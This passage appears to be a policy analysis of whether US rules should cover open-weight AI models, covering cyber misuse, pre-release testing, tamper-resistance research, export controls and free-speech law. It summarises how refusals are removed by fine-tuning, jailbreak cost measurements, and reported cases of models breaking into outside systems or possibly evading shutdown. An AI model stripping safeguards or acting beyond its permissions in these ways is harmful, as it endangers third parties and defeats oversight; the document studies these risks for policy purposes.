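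4. Attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them.
5. Restricting closed models therefore takes more from defenders than from attackers.

Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He concedes that this would help some attackers, but he worries more about models under China's indirect control running commands on most servers in democracies. His argument doesn't support a closed-only rule, since he opposes restrictions on the models it would cover.

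The autumn's evidence supports the third step of Saxe's argument but only partly fits the fourth. Attackers often choose closed models first, and they keep using them when they can find a reseller or a stolen key. Effective monitoring and refusals drive them to open-weight models. A rule requiring closed developers to check their customers and detect resold access would therefore have some effect, because it would push attackers towards weaker models or private servers. Saxe himself wants strong monitoring, so he objects mainly to rules that limit who may use a model or delay its release.

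The second step is the most doubtful. Chismon expected attackers to gain more than defenders, at least for a while. Saxe also wrote in July that AI had caused no sudden crisis, which was fair then, but attacks have since risen sharply. But the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness behind the rise, which is consistent with Saxe's view that AI mostly makes existing methods more effective.

The main reply to Saxe is that the newest abilities appear in frontier models first, and an attacker with an older open-weight model doesn't yet have them. Kimi K3, for example, failed to achieve code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws. Frontier models have improved since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says that on December 1 the NCSC reported what it called a significant step up in hacking ability, after two models solved AISI's hardest range, which contained no planted flaws.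 Releasing such a model immediately and without restrictions would give attackers an ability they could not otherwise get for some months.

Saxe and his critics are partly talking about different abilities. Attackers have all the AI they need to find weak passwords and unpatched servers, so holding back a closed model mostly hurts defenders against those attacks. A delay can help against attacks that rely on finding new flaws in well-tested software, as long as defenders get the model in the meantime. The June executive order tries to arrange this by giving trusted partners early access, so its success depends a good deal on how many defenders count as trusted.

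### Whether a short lag weakens the closed-only case

If open models continue to match closed models' cyber capabilities within a few months, the case for regulating only closed developers is weaker for human-directed hacking than for loss of control. Attackers need little beyond a capable model, so they could use an open one once it catches up. Closed developers would still keep their lead in automated AI research, because downloading a model does not provide the computing power that research requires.

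This comparison could change if the lag lengthens. Open-weight developers had not matched the April jump by July, and if closed models keep making jumps of that size, the four-to-seven-month estimate will become too low. With a lag of a year or more, closed developers would be the only source of the most dangerous hacking tools for long enough that a rule covering only them would address much of the risk.

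The best argument for a closed-only cyber rule under a short lag is that the first few months may matter most. A new model may be able to find many flaws that everyone had missed, and if defenders find and repair most of them before May, the equivalent open-weight model will be much less dangerous when it arrives. This head start helps with flaws that a software company can fix for all its users at once, but it does little for neglected servers and reused passwords. Martin quotes the NCSC as finding that basic security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

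The comparison also depends on the kind of loss of control. An agent can break into another company's systems without a laboratory's computing power, so if open models soon matched closed ones, the case for regulating only closed developers would weaken nearly as much for escaped agents as for hacking. Only the risk from automated research would remain concentrated in a few companies.

The autumn attacks are also a problem for supporters of a common rule. DeepSeek Flash models are cheap and probably well short of the state of the art, so a review that included open-weight models but kept the federal framework's capability condition might not have covered them. A lower threshold would cover them, but also a great many harmless models.

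Better records of attacks would help to settle how much it matters whether a model is open or closed. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, how the attacker got access to it (a download, a host, a reseller or a stolen key) and whether a closed model had refused first. If most serious attacks involved recent closed models reached through resellers, regulators would be right to start with closed-source developers. If most involved private copies of older open-weight models, even a perfect rule that covered only closed models would miss them.

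## Whether safety testing of open-weight models is worth doing

If open-weight models keep matching closed ones within months, any ability that prompts officials to review a closed model will soon appear in one that anyone can download. Officials could review that model too, before its developer publishes the weights. Supporters of the federal exemption doubt that this would achieve much, because others would alter the model as soon as they had it.

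### From final training to a year after release

Suppose two developers finish training equally capable models. One plans to sell access to its model, and the other plans to publish the weights. Until release, both can test their models, retrain them, postpone the launch or abandon it.

This period can continue after the public starts using the model. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before it put the weights on Hugging Face on July 27, 2026, according to Forkast. Until then, it had the same control over the model as a closed developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recommends using this time to widen access in stages and adjust the safeguards before full release.

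A developer loses these options once it publishes a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

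| Stage | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | Developer can test, retrain or cancel | Same |
| Testing before release | Developer and officials can examine the model and the filters around it | Same, but people who download the model can leave out the filters |
| Hosted preview, if any | Developer can monitor use, fix faults or withdraw the model | Same |
| Release day | Customers get access, and the developer keeps the weights | Anyone can copy the weights and start altering them |
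| First months | Developer can tighten safeguards for everyone, close accounts or restore an older version | Developer can publish a better version, and hosts can refuse customers, but existing copies stay as they are |
| One year later | Developer can retest the model with newer tools, change it or retire it | Anyone can retest the model, but nobody can recall the copies |

Outside researchers can keep testing a published model for as long as they like, whereas they need the developer's cooperation to study a closed one. The last row includes this advantage of open weights.

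People can start altering an open-weight model on the day of its release. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on October 15, 2026, under the name Muse Spark Open. Tools for training it further were ready the same day, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The model also runs on two Apple desktop computers, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports, so an owner can use it where no outside company can monitor it.

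### Oktenli's argument for the exemption

Burak Oktenli defended the exemption in the Washington Examiner in August 2026 by contrasting closed and open-weight models. A review of a closed model examines a specific product that its developer will continue to control. Once a developer publishes weights, however, researchers, companies and governments fine-tune them, compress them and combine them with tools, producing thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and still leave users with a "misleading government-approved glow". He would rather have officials test high-risk systems in operation.

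He is right that officials could not test every variant. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their refusals removed, according to Transformer. Even identifying the variants is hard. Oktenli suggests that developers publish hashes, short codes computed from a file, so that users can confirm they have the original. But a hash changes whenever anyone alters the file, so it cannot link a variant to its source. Researchers have methods for inferring from a model's weights which model it was derived from, but Casper and colleagues estimate that applying them across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

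Testing systems as they run requires the operator's cooperation. A power company can show an inspector how it has connected a model to its equipment, but a ransomware group will not. Oktenli's proposal therefore works better against loss of control than against criminal hacking, because a lawful business may well give an agent too much access by mistake and would want to find out.

He suggests that open-weight developers publish repeatable capability tests, which would have little point if tests of the original model were worthless within days. His argument is stronger against mandatory federal review and government approval than against testing itself.

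### MacCarthy's reply

Mark MacCarthy replied to this kind of argument a week later. He regards publishing the weights as a "separate business decision" that does not affect a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had got into another company's systems during a test. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to excuse Muse Spark 1.2 from the same testing because Meta planned to publish its weights.

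The usual objection is that users can strip out whatever safeguards the test examined. MacCarthy answers that closed models are vulnerable too, through fine-tuning and distillation, and that the possibility of removing a safety feature is no reason to leave it out. (Distillation does not change the closed model itself, but it can reproduce some of its abilities in a model without the safeguards.)

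Some evidence supports MacCarthy's comparison. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get four closed models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Closed models can therefore have weak safeguards. But the two models whose safeguards held also count against MacCarthy, because a developer cannot keep such protections in place once a model's weights are published.

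His argument is more convincing for people who never try to remove a model's safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave unacceptable answers to 44% of 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the best two. The figures come from Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in testing, but the difference is large. Better refusals in the open-weight model would stop some casual misuse by people who use it unmodified.

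Testing refusals is less useful against determined attackers, who can remove a model's guardrails. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The example shows why the subject is worrying, but it does little to support testing refusals, since a perfect score for the original model would not have predicted how the altered copy responded. It would be more useful to know whether the answer was good enough to help anyone make the virus, which depends on the model's capability.

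### The last chance to act

The best reason to test open-weight models is that publication is permanent, though neither writer emphasizes this. Suppose an evaluator discovers a dangerous ability two months after release. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it that day, but everyone who has downloaded an open model can keep it indefinitely. Finding the problem before release is therefore worth more when the developer plans to publish the weights.

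Özcan and colleagues note that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers of these models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the models.

A review could delay publication, which matters in a competitive market, but it need not always do so. Meta's plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 was public by mid-August, and the weights came out two months later. A 30-day review could have fitted into those two months, although Meta also gave the open version extra safety training before releasing it. Other developers may leave less time between announcing a release and publishing the weights.

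Testing is only worthwhile if someone can act on the result. A developer whose model fails a test can keep it hosted, or retrain it before publishing the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons. Government would have more influence if it could block distribution of a model that failed. Even without that power, officials who knew a new hacking ability was about to become public could warn software makers and give them time to prepare.

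### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer can meet much of Oktenli's objection by building the most dangerous variant it can and testing that one. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They then worked through these steps:

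1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general abilities stayed about the same.
2. They trained it further in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it specialist material and practice with a web browser. For hacking, it practised on 264 security puzzles.
3. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability.

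The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it beat o3 by one point. On most of these tests, an existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss.

The training made very little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and misusing tools, which specialised training did not fix.

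OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The hacking result matters most for Oktenli's argument. Researchers with some of the best training methods in the industry altered the model, and its measured hacking ability barely changed, so a capability test of the original would still have been a fair guide to the altered version. But this is only one model, and its developer had already trained it extensively to use tools. Attackers might have more room to improve a model that had received less of this training.

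The test could also have missed some danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they had not put the filtered biology material back into the model. They could not give rival models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models.

Wallace and colleagues also judged gpt-oss partly by how much it added to the risk from models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding one model achieves little if an equivalent is available. But a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming to add much risk. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

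The study largely left out loss of control. Its tests measured what the model could do for an attacker, and OpenAI did not try to maximise the model's capacity for self-improvement, which it considered far from dangerous. A developer worried about runaway agents would also have to test whether altered versions attack outsiders or evade shutdown without being told to.

This kind of testing is itself hazardous because it leaves the developer with a model built to be harmful. OpenAI kept the weights of its altered versions private. Any company or government body that repeated the exercise with a more capable model would need to protect the altered model at least as well as it would a closed frontier model.

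The reassuring result from 2025 does not carry over to current models, as Kimi K3's occasional success in AISI's simulated network attack shows.

### What developers have done since

Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation available in October 2025 for ten widely downloaded model families from that year, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering. None reported training designed to resist tampering, although six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but, according to Transformer, presented no comparable evaluations.

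In a more recent case, Meta reports that it evaluated Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework. Meta also reports strong safeguards, but its announcement does not mention testing a version of the model trained to be harmful. The company refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. Until Meta describes how it dealt with tampering, outsiders cannot tell whether the thresholds apply to the model as released or to versions an attacker could create by modifying it.

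Government evaluations have a related weakness. AISI did not push open-weight models to their limits when it estimated how far they lagged behind closed ones. Its testing was enough for that estimate, but an official deciding whether a model was safe to publish would need a harder test.

### How long safeguards last

Developers can try to make a model refuse harmful requests or keep it from learning dangerous material. Recent research gives very different results for these two approaches.

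Trained refusals are fragile. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most effective settings. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and convincing answers. To ensure the altered models were still useful, they counted only attacks that reduced performance on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

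Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter. Defences designed to resist tampering mostly failed. One lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge with it, compared with 0.45 without it.

According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps. In each step, the computer processes a batch of examples and then slightly adjusts the weights. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

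Filtering the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained after documents related to dangerous biology were removed. The stricter filter removed 8% to 10% of documents, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

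The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Combining supplied information with fine-tuning defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. Their fine-tuning attacks also took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the results do not show how well the filter would resist an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined.

Newer methods may last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained the model to do badly on the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Larger models may also benefit more from filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026)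 cites an earlier study that found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss also suggests that not every filter will work. The company roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data and found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. This was a much weaker test than removing nearly all of the material, because a model can learn a great deal from the half that remains.

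The larger problem for cyber risk is that data filtering has had its best results in biology. A developer can remove much of specialised virology from the training data and still have a good general assistant. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as programming and defending computers, which are among the main reasons people want these models. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate harmful cyber knowledge from useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes such dual-use information as hard to filter, but still presents filtering as the safer option while safeguards added after training remain so weak. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences.

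### Testing capability rather than refusals

The case against testing safeguards is strong for open-weight models because a good refusal score describes the version the developer released, and an attacker can modify the model for very little money so that the score no longer applies. The tests are still worth running because they are cheap and many people use the released version, but officials should not rely on them to decide whether publishing a powerful model is safe.

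The same objection is much weaker against capability tests. If the original model can break into a well-defended network, downloaded copies can too, whether or not users remove their refusals. Modifications and better tools can make a model more capable, so a capability test shows the least it can do. An alarming result remains valid after the weights are published, but a reassuring one may become too optimistic. Evaluators can allow for this by testing a maliciously fine-tuned version, leaving a margin below the danger level and repeating the test when much better tools appear.

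Officials could also publish test results, such as how often a model completed a simulated attack, without declaring the model safe. Defenders could use the results to prepare, and the government would avoid giving the false assurance that worries Oktenli.

Tests for loss of control fall in between. Whether an agent attacks outsiders without being told to depends on its abilities, its training and, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in, the instructions and software around it. Users can easily change all of these except the abilities. A test before publication can warn people who plan to use the model unchanged, but a business that retrains the model or gives it new permissions will learn more by testing the running system, as Oktenli proposes.

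Testing a maliciously fine-tuned version would also reward developers for safeguards that are hard to remove. Refusals that an attacker can easily remove would not change the result, but a filter that kept a model from learning a dangerous skill would lower its worst-case score. A developer that found a way to keep a model from learning to hack could then publish a model it would otherwise have had to keep closed.

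## How far US law can reach published weights and foreign developers

The US government can regulate American open-weight developers as easily as closed ones until they publish their weights. US law also reaches many of the websites, cloud companies and buyers that bring Chinese models to American users. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a test before publication helps only if someone can make the developer run it. Supporters of a closed-only rule therefore often conclude that the government can in practice regulate only closed American developers. They are right about copies that people have already downloaded, and largely right about what Chinese companies do in China.

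### American developers before publication

Congress could require both Meta and Anthropic to test their unreleased models, secure the weights, report incidents or delay a release, and could fine either for refusing. No such law could stop a thief from leaking the weights, or a small company from moving abroad to publish there.

Officials have no statute written for this purpose. The closest thing to a compulsory tool is the Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 12, 2026, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The controls lasted nearly three weeks.

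The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform an individual company that it needs a licence for specific exports.

It is doubtful that either ground covers a hosted model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a provider "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is far from clear that remote use of a model counts as an export under the regulations.

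This doubt weakens the idea that closed models are easier to regulate. Sending model weights to a foreigner is much more clearly an export than having a hosted model answer a foreigner's question. If Commerce can send such a letter about a hosted model, it would seem to have at least as good a case for sending one to an American developer that is about to publish its weights. But the developer would have to receive the letter before publication, because export rules have long excluded most technology and software that anyone can freely obtain.

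### Export controls on weights

The Biden administration wrote that exclusion into its own control on model weights, which it announced in January 2025 as part of a larger rule on advanced chips. The control required a licence to send certain weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It left out three groups of models:

- Open-weight models were exempt however capable they were. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open AI development outside the export control system.
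- Closed models were exempt if their developers had used fewer than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train them, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains.
- Closed models above that threshold were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

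Under the third exemption, the control on any closed model would have expired once an open-weight model overtook it. CAISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were six and eight months behind in general ability. With a lag of that length, the control on a new closed model would have lasted well under a year. The rule covered only closed models, but the exemption at least allowed for the limit of that approach, since guarding a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model.

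The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. That August, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, favoured exporting American open-weight models and contrasted the administration's approach with an earlier debate in Washington about banning open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

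Congress had considered going further with the ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of May 2024. It would have given Commerce express authority to control exports of AI systems and to stop Americans from helping foreigners build dangerous ones. It was also meant to remove legal obstacles to controlling open-source models. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee but never became law. It would have given the government more power over an American developer planning to publish a model, though Commerce would still have had to write the controls. It would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

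Critics doubt that export controls suit AI models. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, writes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. According to an article in Just Security, export controls would require developers of open models to check who their users were, so the models would no longer be open, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

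Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Published weights are a poor one, because the developer no longer decides who gets them. Companies that still control something users or developers need, such as storage, rented computers or chips, are better chokepoints.

### Websites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, especially Hugging Face, an American company. MacCarthy is right that US law can reach Hugging Face. Congress could require such sites to remove a model that failed a test, or to offer new models above some capability level only after a review. Either rule would apply to Moonshot's models as well as Meta's, without the government needing any power over Moonshot.

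Removal would matter most to ordinary businesses, which prefer a well-known source and have lawyers to tell them what they may use. It would do much less to stop criminals, because Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, from China, and people can also share weights over file-sharing networks.

Regulators can control large models more effectively through cloud companies, because few people can run these models on their own machines. Axios reported that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee how a model will behave, so many would probably have stopped offering Chinese models. A narrower rule could require hosts to check their customers' identities, watch for attacks and cut off abusers.

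In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large model with potential for misuse. The proposal never took effect, and Trump later revoked the executive order behind its reporting duties.

Cloud companies can also help with loss of control. If an agent built on a downloaded model starts attacking other systems from rented servers, the cloud company can shut those servers down even though the model's developer cannot. The company must first notice the attack, or a victim must trace it to the company's servers. This does not work if the agent runs on a private machine or a foreign cloud, or if the attacker buys access directly from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that runs the model on its own servers.

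### Copies that people already have

To recall a published model, officials would have to find every copy. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss, a popular model would have about 100,000 copies after one day. Suppose officials then ordered every website to delete it, and somehow destroyed 99.9% of the copies. About 100 would remain, and a single copy is enough to supply everyone again. (Some downloads are repeats by the same user, so the real number of copies would be lower.)

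In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers. Someone put them on a file-sharing network within about a week, and copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests.

The government can still punish people for what they do with a copy of a published model, and it can discourage businesses from using one. But neither measure will stop an attacker who is abroad or doesn't expect to be caught, whether the model is Chinese or American.

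### What Washington has done about Chinese models

The August framework put no restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, but the administration has other tools. Hoefer, the lobbyist who called the framework the wrong tool for Kimi K3, told Axios that limits on Chinese models are "an access and procurement fight that's still being negotiated separately".

| Date | Action | Effect on Chinese weights already published |
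|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | A panel of officials approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese firms | None, because the administration held off |
| July 2026 | Senior officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models and threatened sanctions | None directly |
| October 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order against DeepSeek | Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek products |
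| November 2026 | Commerce restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced American chips | None, though future models may take longer |
| November 2026 | Commerce blacklisted a Singapore unit of Alibaba over alleged chip diversion | None |

**Federal purchasing.** The DHS order is the most direct action against a Chinese open-weight developer so far. It bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products but does not stop private businesses or individuals from using them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order is based on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds that the order dates from July 24, allows agencies to request exceptions, and does not cover national security systems.

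The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This part is much harder to enforce because an agency may not know which model a supplier's software uses. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking these products as a major challenge.

Bills in Congress would widen the purchasing ban. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply similar limits to the Pentagon. It names ten companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and also covers models made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted one. Neither measure had become law by mid-October, when Zhou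 (2026) reviewed them in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

Government purchasing rules can affect what companies sell to other customers. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private hospitals may not want to maintain two versions of its product, and Zhou expects some firms to reduce their use of Chinese models for this reason. The rules protect government systems from flaws or hidden behaviour in the models, but they do little about cyberattacks because attackers don't depend on federal contracts.

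**Blacklisting.** The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. In June the administration delayed adding DeepSeek to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A month later Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that some listings seemed certain. Zhou found that no listings over distillation had followed by mid-October.

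Even a listing might not keep a company's models out of the United States. Axios describes it as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, but the list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a company. It may not forbid Americans from downloading weights the company has already published. A listing would give Hugging Face and the cloud companies a strong reason to stop doing business with the developer, though losing its American supplies might hurt the developer more.

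Treasury sanctions are broader because they can forbid almost all dealings with a company. But many rest on an emergency-powers law that excludes "information or informational materials", and a company could argue that this exclusion covers weights. Courts relied on the same exclusion in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

On November 16 Commerce issued a rule to block Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as closing a gap that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Later that month Commerce added Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex and the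 data-centre company Megaspeed to the Entity List. Alibaba says it will fight the listing and that Apex never diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

Chip rules cannot restrict a model that is already published, but they could delay the next one. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still arrived four months behind the best closed models, and those kept improving steadily, a 12-month interval would raise Moonshot's average lag from seven months to ten, because its newest model would fall further behind until the next release. Releases by other Chinese companies could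 partly offset this unless the same rules slowed them too.

A longer gap would strengthen the case for regulating closed developers first. Still, some analysts doubt that denying China access to technology works. An essay in Lawfare calls the belief that denial keeps the United States ahead one of two basic fallacies in American AI policy.

Closed American developers also control the outputs that others use for distillation. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It is uncertain how much this will slow Chinese developers. According to Uren, Dean Ball of OpenAI said that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert also considers the importance of distillation overstated.

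### Whether weights are speech

An American who wants to publish or download weights might challenge a restriction under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which ban speech in advance or require permission first. Requiring a licence to publish weights would look like a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A district court held that the paper and the program's source code were both speech, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley*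 (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected as speech but acknowledged that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does.

These cases do not settle whether the First Amendment protects weights. Source code can communicate ideas because programmers write it in a language other people can read, whereas weights are billions of numbers set during training that nobody can read like a program. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

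An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression. On that view, a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a middle position. It does not treat a model's outputs as one person communicating with another, but it accepts that some laws on AI systems or their weights could be unconstitutional.

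The dispute supports a closed-only rule less than it might seem, because Mark and Scher also regard restrictions on access to a hosted model as a form of prior restraint, and a closed developer could raise a similar objection. The type of duty probably matters more than the type of release, since a power to forbid release lets the government stop publication, while a requirement to test a model or secure its weights does not in itself stop anyone from publishing.

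Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. These protections would improve the system's chance of surviving if a court later decided that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of proof, and the speaker must be able to get a quick court ruling. Bernstein won partly because the encryption rules lacked such safeguards.

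A compulsory version of the federal framework would meet only some of these conditions. Its 30-day limit is short and fixed. But the administration has kept its definition of a covered model private, and the NSA's benchmark is classified, so a developer would struggle to prove in court that officials had applied them wrongly. The law would need published criteria and a way for judges to see secret evidence.

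A Chinese developer abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas, and American companies that host Chinese models could also object to restrictions. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, so Congress can sometimes restrict a foreign-owned product by regulating its distributors. But the justices relied heavily on the danger of China collecting Americans' data, and a model running on its user's own machine need not send any data to China.

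### Bargaining with Beijing

If the United States regulated only its own open-weight developers, American users could switch to Chinese models that had not passed any test. The rule would then burden Meta and Reflection AI without covering the most capable open-weight models. This objection is weaker against a rule that also covers American hosts. Officials can test a published Chinese model without its developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they cannot delay its release.

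Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". A permanent exemption would also weaken US officials' bargaining position. They could offer Chinese models a place on American websites, clouds and purchasing lists if the developers tested them before publication and shared the results. Officials would have much less to offer if a law guaranteed access to every open-weight model.

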